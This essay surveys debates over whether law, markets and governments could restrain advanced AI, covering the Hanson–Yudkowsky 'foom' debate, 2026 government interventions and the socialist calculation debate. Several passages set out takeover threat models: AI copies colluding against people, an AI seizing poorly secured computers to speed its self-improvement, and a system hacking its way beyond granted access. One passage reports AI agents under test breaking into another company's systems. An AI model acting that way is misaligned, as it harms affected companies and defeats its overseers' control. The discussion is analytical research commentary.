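A corporation has to deal with other companies its own size, larger alliances, governments and the public. Arbital stresses that all of these consist of people who think at the same speed as the corporation's own staff. Miles adds that large companies are slow to react, which is a big part of why even governments can sometimes act fast enough to deal with them. A superintelligence would face rivals of similar strength only if no single AI got far ahead. Even then, the rivals might cooperate against people, especially if they were copies of one system, although a conspiracy is hard to organise in secret. AI Impacts suggests that people could handle AI systems as they handle companies, by tracking which ones are trustworthy and making them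 compete for users, which would catch the faults that users can see.

Corporations also depend on people, who can refuse orders or leak secret schemes. Grace expects AI systems to depend on people too, because power in a modern society comes from being able to earn, own property, vote and be heard, and people can deny machines all of these. But companies have good commercial reasons to remove this dependence. Each job that passes from an employee to an AI leaves one fewer person who could object, and businesses that give AI agents access to their accounts and suppliers usually do so because the agents work better with it. An AI would still need electricity and chips, but it might get them from firms that didn't know what they were helping it do.

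Companies are also restrained by penalties that fall on individuals, since a chief executive can go to prison for something that made the company money. Arbital gives the extreme example of a corporation that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might gain, but much of the gain would go to people who hadn't risked prison to arrange it. This mismatch makes companies more cautious than a single-minded pursuer of profit would be. An AI whose copies share one goal wouldn't have this mismatch, because a copy that cared only about paperclips would accept deletion if that led to more paperclips. Kuipers observes that a corporation can't feel shame or guilt, so social pressure has to work through the people inside it. An AI has no people inside it, so the pressure has to fall on whoever owns it.

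### Whether law would hold

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people worry too much about what future machines will want. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for work, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, and few would study surveys of the residents' values. Hanson would judge AI systems in the same way. While they are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are, we will be like pensioners who have moved abroad, with few useful skills but with savings that the law protects. The economy will be so rich that those savings should buy a comfortable life.

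The argument depends on AI systems using the same law among themselves as they use with us. If a thousand of them all owned property, they would have a reason to keep property safe, and robbing humans might make each of them fear being robbed next. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently, and that others need only be similar enough to us for these methods to work.

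A reader of Hanson's post replied that such law would have to prevent any one party from centralising power. A single dominant AI would have no equals and so would not need a law among them. Even if there were many AI systems, their law could protect only themselves, just as European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while breaking treaties with the peoples whose land they were taking. Another response, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, agrees with Hanson about law where each party wants good things only for itself. But it points out that trading with the world economy is worth far less to you than having the world economy want above all to please you. Law might let people keep what they have, but an AI that shared their values would try to give them much more.

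Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend institutions on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them. They distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from what it can change in the world (its power). They argue that humans became powerful more through their tools than through raw intelligence, and that people can decide how much power to give a capable machine. They would limit that power with methods familiar from other industries, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic cut-outs and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. They would also rather make society resilient than try to stop the technology from spreading, because they think restricting it concentrates power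 and creates single points of failure.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI takes time to affect society even when everyone gets access to it at once. They see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, because the two sides disagree about what causes technology to change society. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still treats whether AI is "normal" as the fundamental question.

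Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a capable system is harmless if it isn't connected to anything, and that its owners choose the connections. But owners keep adding connections, because an agent that has to ask permission at every step is much less useful. The argument also has a gap concerning superintelligence. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they say that the division of labour they describe, with people increasingly employed to control AI, does not apply to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually presented. If they are wrong about that, their methods have to work on systems those methods weren't designed for. Auditors would have the same trouble judging such systems as Danzig's supervisors would, and a system good enough at breaking into computers can get more access than its owners gave it.

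### What governments did in 2026

The United States government tested its control over advanced AI in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on a Tuesday but strictly limited access to a more advanced model, Mythos 5, because of fears about cybersecurity. That Friday, 12 June, the government ordered the company to prevent foreign nationals from using either model. It took both offline the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic said the order didn't specify the security concern. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways round the models' safeguards.

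The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). By then Anthropic was no longer the only company affected. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described OpenAI's next model as waiting for government approval.

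So a government can stop a leading AI model within three days of its release. That is much faster than people who doubt institutions tend to assume, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The order worked because Anthropic controlled the computers the models ran on, and because a company with customers, staff and a legal address obeys an order even when it objects. It put no pressure on the model itself. The order would not have worked if the public had already downloaded the model, or if copies had been running on machines no one knew about.

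The administration also gave up clear rules to act quickly. ABC News quotes Anthropic as accepting that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts only after the event, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for such models but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials who act fast without clear tests may block a harmless model and let a dangerous one through.

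Courts are slower. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and the attack foreseeable. Four months is quick for a lawsuit, but the harm was already done. At a panel on such failures, a director of the legal research group LawAI argued that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough, and called for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate before the next serious incident.

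The suit, like the export order, is against the company. It may make OpenAI and its rivals more careful, as fines and prison sentences have done in other industries, and that matters a good deal while developers can still control what they build. But Hanson's proposal also needs AI systems that obey the law because they have something to lose by breaking it. At present they own nothing, so a court has nothing to take from them. Property and legal rights would create that incentive, but they are also the sources of power that Grace expects people to withhold.

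## The argument that one AI could outgrow the world economy, and the case against it

Lawsuits and export orders restrain an AI developer because the state is much stronger than the developer. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this could change within weeks. A single AI that improved its own thinking might become more capable than everyone else put together before the rest of the world could react. Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with him, found this very hard to believe, and the two argued about it for most of that November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for the sudden rise in capability that Yudkowsky expected.

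Both men thought AI would transform the economy, and Hanson expected growth far faster than anything in history. They disagreed about whether one project, starting with very little, could get far ahead of everyone else.

### Improving the thing that does the improving

People already use what they learn to make further advances. A faster computer helps engineers design the next one, and better steel makes better machine tools. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that the brains of the people in this loop have hardly changed in recorded history. Engineers who double the speed of a chip don't think any faster themselves, but an AI running on the chip would think twice as fast, and it could also rewrite the methods by which it thinks.

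In the debate, Yudkowsky compared an AI improving its own intelligence to reinvesting interest. If you put £100 into a bond that pays 10% a year and spend the interest, you receive £200 in interest over twenty years. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, you gain £573. Without reinvestment, the return grows linearly as *y* = *mt*, where *t* is time and *m* is the rate of return. With reinvestment, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives exponential growth, *y* = *e*ᵐᵗ. Yudkowsky thinks human progress is already roughly exponential with constant brains, so an AI that also reinvested in its own intelligence should grow even faster.

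Yudkowsky's simplest illustration starts from the old rule that computers double in speed every eighteen months. If the researchers run on those computers, the first doubling takes eighteen months, but then they work twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. These times add up to thirty-six months, at which point the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky calls this argument "fully naive". Physical limits would stop the process, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thinks it would be odd if progress continued at its old pace once the computers were doing the research.

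Whether such a loop takes off depends on how much each gain adds to the next. If an AI makes one unit of improvement, and each unit makes *k* more possible, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*), which is twice the first gain at *k* = 0.5 and ten times at *k* = 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Small differences in *k* near 1 therefore have large effects. After fifty rounds, a *k* of 0.9 has produced just under ten units and a *k* of 1.1 has produced about 1,160.

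Yudkowsky took *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. In the first self-sustaining reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The rise was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If they had all come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory would need years per round, but one that edited its own code or rented more computers might need hours. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour multiplies your money by about 6,300 in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold once a year.

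Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", *k* is well below 1, because most hard problems need exponentially more work for each equal step of progress. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually. He attributes roughly the combustion view to Hanson. In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short.

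Chess shows why past cases don't settle whether an AI's self-improvement would accelerate or fizzle. Giving the same chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only steadily, which seems to suggest a fizzle. But Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 scored 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Better software brought much higher returns than more hardware, and an AI that could choose would invest in the software.

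In the debate, Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that a loop that feeds back on itself should either die out quickly or blow up, because steady growth would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Goetz, a reader of Overcoming Bias, replied that this holds only if nothing in the process counteracts the growth, and that research on a single topic usually gives smaller and smaller returns. Keeping chips on their old curve of improvement had taken exponentially growing investment. Yudkowsky asked for an example of something that would counteract the growth and that a clever AI couldn't remove. He said the human examples he could think of, such as spreading paperwork, come from people being stupid or wanting different things.

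Goetz has the stronger argument, since *k* need not stay the same. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 each round as the easy improvements run out. The gains grow for several rounds and then shrink, adding up to about fifteen times the first one. This outcome falls between a fizzle and an unlimited explosion, and it could still change the world if the first gain was large. Anyone predicting an explosion has to estimate how high *k* starts and how fast it falls, and nobody had measured either in 2008.

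Yudkowsky also described how *k* might suddenly jump. In his example, an AI that needs fifty years to make its planned improvements might take over thousands of poorly secured computers, or earn enough to rent them. Every later improvement would then run on far more hardware and be worth more, much as adding uranium bricks to a pile makes each neutron more likely to hit something.

### Humans and chimpanzees

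Yudkowsky's main evidence that *k* might be large comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', a difference that evolved in roughly five million years. If each step towards greater intelligence were much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken much longer. But going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection also works extremely slowly. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of a hundred thousand, whereas a programmer can write a complicated new mechanism in a day.

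He gets a second clue from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total in humans. When a mutation made some part of the brain more efficient, our ancestors could have kept the same abilities with a smaller brain, but their brains grew. Economists know this pattern from lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total. The growth in brain size suggests that better mental software made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, so the two kinds of improvement reinforced each other.

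The usual objection is that humans gained their great advantage by beginning to accumulate knowledge, which a species can do only once. One person alone isn't vastly more powerful than one chimpanzee, but language lets people add to what earlier generations learned. Hanson similarly thinks that human mental abilities differ only a little from those of other primates, but by enough to let us pass on innovations and so out-compete them. If accumulated knowledge explains most of our lead, a somewhat better brain than ours might bring only a modest advantage.

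Yudkowsky argues both sides of the objection. Humans may be barely past the threshold for sharing skills, since we pass them on slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems might copy a skill directly and run a thousand copies of their best thinker. On the other hand, the first small amount of sharing may be worth more than all the rest. A thousand people who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but even with perfect sharing, a thousand might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. If so, it is strange that printing seems to have had such large effects, since it only improved on writing. Sharing also can't explain everything, because no amount of it would teach chimpanzees linear algebra.

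The fossil record is evidence against the idea that intelligence gets impossibly hard just before the human level. But it comes from a single line of apes, and it is very weak evidence about how much lies above that level. Language models also complicate the objection, because they learn from human texts and so start with much of what our culture has accumulated. They can benefit from our one-time gain without repeating it.

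### A blacksmith cannot forge an industry

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, and asked his readers to judge it as investors. UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Tools have always helped improve other tools, but Hanson counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history that greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince anyone that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

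The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked text. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. His tools hadn't made the team dramatically better even at making tools. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop of using tools to build better tools wasn't recursive enough, since a mouse doesn't change the brain of the person using it.

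Hanson gave his fullest reasons in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He treats "intelligence" as just a name for being good at many mental tasks on average. A brain does those tasks by combining many specialised parts, or modules, refined by evolution, and software does them by combining modules written by programmers. Most tasks need several modules at once. A system that innovates well across many fields would therefore need thousands of good modules, and one that innovates much better than the world would need much better versions of nearly all of them. Hanson thinks a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could not do nearly that much work.

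He accepts that better software makes it easier to write software. But a project gains on the world only if this feedback is stronger inside the project than outside it. Suppose a new programming tool makes its inventor's staff 30% more productive and everyone who buys it 25% more productive. The inventor then gains only 4% on its customers. It could keep the whole advantage by refusing to sell the tool, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its next project. UberTool has to grow fastest during the period when it has no customers to provide that revenue.

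Hanson ends the post by comparing superintelligence to industry, which nobody could have created alone because it needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that a great new power called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging it by himself, carrying it into the town square and ordering everybody to bow. Hanson thinks that superintelligence, like industry, has no one place to improve it.

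One reader replied that the fastest changes often come from seeing a problem differently. Malcolm McLean, for example, reorganised world trade by treating the box as the thing to transport, without inventing ships or lorries. This example mostly supports Hanson, because ports took decades to install the cranes that containers needed, and rival shipping lines adopted the box too. A better objection is that a single improvement to a general method of learning could improve thousands of skills at once. Hanson denied that there were many such gains to find, saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of architecture (a system's overall design) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

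### How fast one project would have to grow

Hanson disputed the idea that a project could start with "a tiny fraction" of the world's resources and take over within a few weeks. For example, if a project grew from 0.01% of the world's resources to the equivalent of half of them in four weeks, it would grow 5,000-fold. That is about 12.3 doublings, or one every 2.3 days. By Hanson's figure, the world economy takes about fifteen years to double, so the project would have to grow about 2,400 times as fast.

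Whether one AI project could outgrow the world economy depends heavily on how long it has. Bostrom calls a rise that takes months or years "moderate". If the project took two years, it would have to double about every two months, some ninety times as fast as the world economy. That growth would still be extraordinary for a company of any size, but a few start-ups have briefly sustained something similar.

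The calculation also treats every gain as growth, but an AI that breaks into a million computers increases its own resources without adding to the world's. Yudkowsky's scenario relies partly on seizing or renting what already exists, followed by advanced manufacturing that makes existing factories matter less. If one invention can do the work of thousands of firms, the number of doublings in ordinary resources is a poor measure of power. Hanson can fairly reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that an AI could get far enough ahead to make such an invention. When Yudkowsky suggested in the debate that an AI could begin by ordering custom proteins from a laboratory, Hanson doubted that a few of those would be enough.

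### Two ways to read the history of growth

Hanson's own forecast is nearly as fast. He sees history as a series of growth modes, each with a fairly steady rate, separated by rare, sudden jumps. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he estimates that the human world doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years or so under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. The shift to farming sped up growth about 250 times, and the shift to industry about 65 times. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson estimated a week to a month.

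If the whole economy doubled every week, it would complete those 12.3 doublings in under three months. Hanson has no objection to growth measured in weeks, but he rejects the idea that one project could grow that way while no one else grows.

The book describes how the next mode might begin. An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do that person's work. Training a skilled worker now takes about twenty years, but a factory that makes computers could turn out copies of a skilled em as fast as it makes the hardware. Labour would then grow as quickly as capital. Hanson grants that one project might make a sudden gain here, because an emulation that almost works is hardly any use. Yudkowsky thought the em economy left out nearly everything interesting. He argued that four chimpanzees can't match one human, so he would rather use extra computing power for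 better-designed minds than for more minds of the same sort.

A disagreement about method lay behind this. Hanson prefers the "outside view", which predicts a new case from the record of similar cases, because people who reason from the details of their own plans are usually overconfident. He also thinks we should test new theories on familiar things before applying them to remote ones. Yudkowsky replies by drawing on the economist Robert Lucas, who showed in 1976 that an observed pattern can break down when the behaviour behind it changes. Human engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip on a regular schedule for decades. But a mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in thirty-one seconds, so Yudkowsky argues that such minds would be unlikely to still need eighteen months to develop the next chip.

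Yudkowsky also complained that the outside view gives everyone a different answer. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the history of computer chips, and one sceptic compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. The complaint is fair, because Hanson's series has only a few members, their relevance to AI is doubtful, and his forecasts of the next doubling time have ranged from a week to a year. But Yudkowsky admitted that his own model gave only a direction, "way up", and no numbers. The mechanism he proposed was plausible, but in 2008 nobody had tested it.

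### How the predictions turned out

Some of what they said can now be compared with events.

| Who and when | What he expected | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time | The strongest systems need large data centres. A better design might yet prove him right |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI programs would be too different from one another to trade what they had learned | Leading models have similar designs, and developers often train one model on another's output |
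| Yudkowsky, 2013 | An explosion might begin when somebody spent unprecedented computing power on algorithms that scale | The spending happened and brought great gains, over years |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | A self-improving AI would solve protein structure prediction on its way to great material power | AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved it in 2020, and no takeover followed |
| Hanson, 2014 | Software might rival human abilities "in centuries" | Within twelve years AI could prove famous conjectures and do a programmer's day of work |
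| Hanson, 2014 | Cheaper hardware drives most progress in software | Progress since then has depended heavily on more computing power |

Hanson's worst mistake was about timing, and it was serious because he used the slow growth of software libraries as evidence of how hard the whole problem was. He also admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He was right that a capable machine would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but machines turned out to be able to learn it by reading. Yudkowsky expected deep insight into the nature of thought to matter most, and he called it pointless to predict AI from trends in computing power, though those trends turned out to be one of the better guides available.

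Hanson's doubts about architecture have held up better than his dates. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel commissioned with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. The study compared collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model architectures from the same years, and found that the data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training. Most of the gains came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. This seems to fit Hanson's picture of many small improvements. However, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so the period studied begins after the biggest change. Its inventors wanted better translation, but the same design also proved good at writing and making images. Hanson had said that to be much better at learning,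 a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, but the transformer improved many kinds together.

The study also supports Yudkowsky's argument in one respect. Patel notes that the people who improved the data were machine-learning researchers with no special knowledge of other subjects. If so, an AI good only at machine-learning research might improve models in all subjects without first becoming expert in thousands of trades.

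Neither man foresaw how large the leading projects would become. Patel (2026) reports a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each unit of it and can outbid everyone else. Hanson was right that a project grows by selling access to what it makes, but he didn't expect those sales to concentrate resources in this way. A project that starts with 1% of the world's resources instead of 0.01% needs only 5.6 doublings to reach half. His argument from size therefore weakens somewhat each year that the largest developers grow faster than the economy, though it still applies to a lone genius or a small secret team.

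### The odds in late 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky have both stayed close to their old positions. In a 2023 essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson wrote that a local explosion would need a chain of unlikely events: an AI would have to find a far better way to improve itself than its rivals had, grow enormously without its owners noticing, and end up with quite different goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their case rests mainly on how hard it would be to control a superintelligence, so it would still matter if one took years to arrive.

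Others now do most of the arguing about speed. Jane Street, a trading firm that hosted a live debate between the two in 2011, announced a panel on the subject for October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). Two of its speakers, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, also met on Patel's podcast on 27 November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

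Erdil explains his doubt in terms very close to the multiplier. Such an explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Better AI would have to use that stock more efficiently to make still better AI, and this loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before stopping, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of this over the next three years at "maybe" 10–20%, because he finds the evidence too weak to support a higher figure. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to speed up a great deal after that.

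Both numbers are high compared with the older argument. A one-in-five chance within about two years is very different from Hanson's "centuries". In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. Erdil's middle estimate for full automation is now 2040. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, goes further than Kokotajlo on one point. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his view that there is a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have the abilities to do it, which contradicts Hanson's view that skills have to come from all over the economy.

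Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He agrees with sceptics that current models are worse than people at most jobs. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but it can't edit his videos. He argues that computers can check results in AI research, as they can in mathematics. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Models could therefore become very good at AI research while still being poor at much else, and then make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

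Cindy Wu, a critic Patel responds to, objects that most of the work is choosing what to measure. Turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat takes data, judgement and expensive repairs. Patel's examples are good tests of general learning, and progress on them would probably carry over to other tasks. But a company that wants a competent video editor or plant manager still has to find out what competence means in that job, and much of this is the kind of small, scattered detail Hanson had in mind. The need to gather this detail is more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one.

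In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Smith doubts that safety debates should centre on an intelligence explosion at all. He recalls that Ramez Naam argued on the same site in September that no explosion was imminent. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), economists and AI insiders still disagree widely about growth even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about how the world changes.

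### Explosive growth without a winner

A rapid rise in AI ability, a rapid rise in output and the victory of one project are separate events, though they are easy to treat as one. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires one project to achieve all this well before anyone else.

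Economic output may grow much more slowly than AI's abilities. The economist Charles Jones explains why with a "weak links" model, in which tasks depend on one another, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. In a simple version, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the remainder at their old speed, the whole job gets done at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and even automating 99% makes it only a hundred times as fast. Further gains depend on automating the remaining tasks, which may be the hardest to automate.

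Weak links delay the boom but don't rule it out. Jones (2026) writes in *AI与我们的经济未来* that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that growth could pass 5% if AI eventually removed nearly all the weak links. At 5%, incomes would double every 14 years instead of every 35. Jones has a timescale of decades in mind and calls his view speculative. After finishing the paper, he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic. His forecast is far below Hanson's, though both describe the whole economy speeding up.

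In such an economy, no single company has to dominate. If ten AI companies of equal size all doubled every month, each would be about 4,000 times larger after a year and would still have a tenth of the market. But very fast growth magnifies small differences in growth rate. If one of the ten doubled every three weeks while the others took a month, it would be forty times the size of each rival by the end of the year and hold about 80% of the market. At today's growth rates, a company with the same proportional edge over the world economy would barely pull ahead in a year. Hanson's economy-wide boom could therefore end with the single dominant project that Yudkowsky feared, unless the other companies kept copying the leader's improvements.

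## The view that markets use knowledge no single mind can gather

A company that owned most of the world's factories would have to decide what each should make. Economists have argued for a century about whether any single planner could do this well. Their argument, the socialist calculation debate, was originally about governments, but people on both sides now apply it to AI.

### From Mises to Hayek

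The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), in which he imagined a state that owned every mine, machine and factory. Its citizens could still trade consumer goods. A beer drinker would swap his ration of soft drinks for beer, and the going rate for a cigar might settle at five cigarettes. But nobody would buy or sell blast furnaces, so they would have no price.

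Mises asked how such a state would decide whether to build a railway and which route to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that one route needs 10,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, and another needs 14,000 tonnes and 1.5 million hours. If steel costs $1,000 a tonne and labour $20 an hour, the first route costs $50 million and the second $44 million. If steel costs $3,000 a tonne, the first route is cheaper, at $70 million compared with $72 million. An engineer who knows everything about both routes still can't choose between them without knowing how badly other people want the steel.

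Mises allowed for some exceptions. He accepted that a father who oversees a whole household can judge such things without calculation, and that a socialist economy in which nothing ever changed could in theory keep the arrangements it inherited from capitalism. He also wrote that one man's mind, "be it ever so cunning", is too weak to weigh all the goods that go into production. A superintelligence might not have that weakness, but it would still need some way to value goods such as steel.

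The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for every input, and factory managers must choose the cheapest methods at those prices. If they order 120 tonnes of copper at a price of 10 and only 100 tonnes exist, the board raises the price to 11. If copper is left over, it lowers the price to 9. Lange thanked Mises for making socialists take the problem seriously.

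Nearly thirty years later, Lange wrote that his task had become much simpler. A computer could solve the equations in "less than a second", and he now saw the market as a computing device from before electronics, one that was slow, swung between gluts and shortages, and might never settle. But he conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to go back to the market for those.

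Hayek's 1945 essay was partly a reply to Lange's original scheme. Hayek agreed that if one mind had all the facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But he thought no mind could have them, because many of the most useful facts are local and don't last. For example, one man earns his living by filling the empty holds of cargo ships, and another knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays. A factory keeps running because one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, which is the kind language models have absorbed most thoroughly, but he thought it was only a small part of the knowledge an economy uses.

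People who cite this debate against AI planners often merge four claims: that the calculation is too large, that the facts are scattered, that much knowledge is unspoken or doesn't exist until somebody tries something, and that people have reasons to mislead a planner. More intelligence would help a lot with some of these problems and very little with others.

### The size of the calculation

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to find the best plan when every product uses fixed amounts of each input. His method, linear programming, is easiest to follow with two products and two inputs.

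Suppose a factory has 100 kg of copper and 150 hours of labour. A pump takes 1 kg of copper and 3 hours of work, and a radiator takes 2 kg and 1 hour. The planner values a pump at 50 and a radiator at 40. If the factory makes *p* pumps and *r* radiators, the planner wants the largest possible value of 50*p* + 40*r*, subject to two limits:

- copper: *p* + 2*r* ≤ 100
- labour: 3*p* + *r* ≤ 150

If the factory makes only pumps, it runs out of labour after 50, worth 2,500. If it makes only radiators, it runs out of copper after 50, worth 2,000. Problems of this type always have a best plan at a corner, where limits meet, and the remaining corner is where both inputs run out together. Solving the two equations gives 40 pumps and 30 radiators, worth 3,200.

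The method also gives a value for each input, which economists call its shadow price. With one more kilogram of copper, the best plan becomes 39.8 pumps and 30.6 radiators, worth 3,214, so a kilogram of copper is worth 14. By the same reasoning, an hour of labour is worth 12. If somebody proposes a kettle that takes 1.5 kg of copper and an hour's work, the planner can see that its inputs are worth 33 elsewhere and reject the kettle if it is worth less than that.

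This answers part of Mises's argument. He accepted that a planner might value a material by working out what would be lost without it, but denied that this could give a price in a common unit. Kantorovich's method produces such a price without anyone trading copper. But the planner still has to know how much copper and labour each product needs, and to supply the figures of 50 and 40.

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked whether the method could plan a whole country. For the fastest algorithms he knew, the guaranteed limit on the work grows roughly as *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of quantities to decide. Doubling *n* multiplies that limit by about 11, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 30 billion.

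In 1983 the Soviet Union made about 12 million products, counting each type of ball bearing separately. Shalizi reports that a good program on a desktop computer could already solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and he generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in different places as different goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes a thousand years. Calculating only the prices and letting factories work out the rest was just as hard, as far as anyone knew. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time.

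Soviet economists knew about the difficulty. In a foreword to Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalls a colleague's joke that, with the help of computers, a complete and fully checked plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years.

Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years assumes one desktop machine. A million such machines would need about nine hours if they could share the work perfectly, or about two months if the smaller problem takes three minutes instead of one second. The machines couldn't share it perfectly, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. But the *n*³·⁵ rule is an upper limit that covers even the hardest cases, and real plans are usually easier. Most products need only a few of the others (a coat needs no cement), so most of the numbers in a real plan are zeros, which a solver can skip. Newer solvers that run on graphics chips take many quick, approximate steps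 in place of a few slow ones, and can handle some problems with tens of millions of variables on a single machine, though twelve billion is still hundreds of times more.

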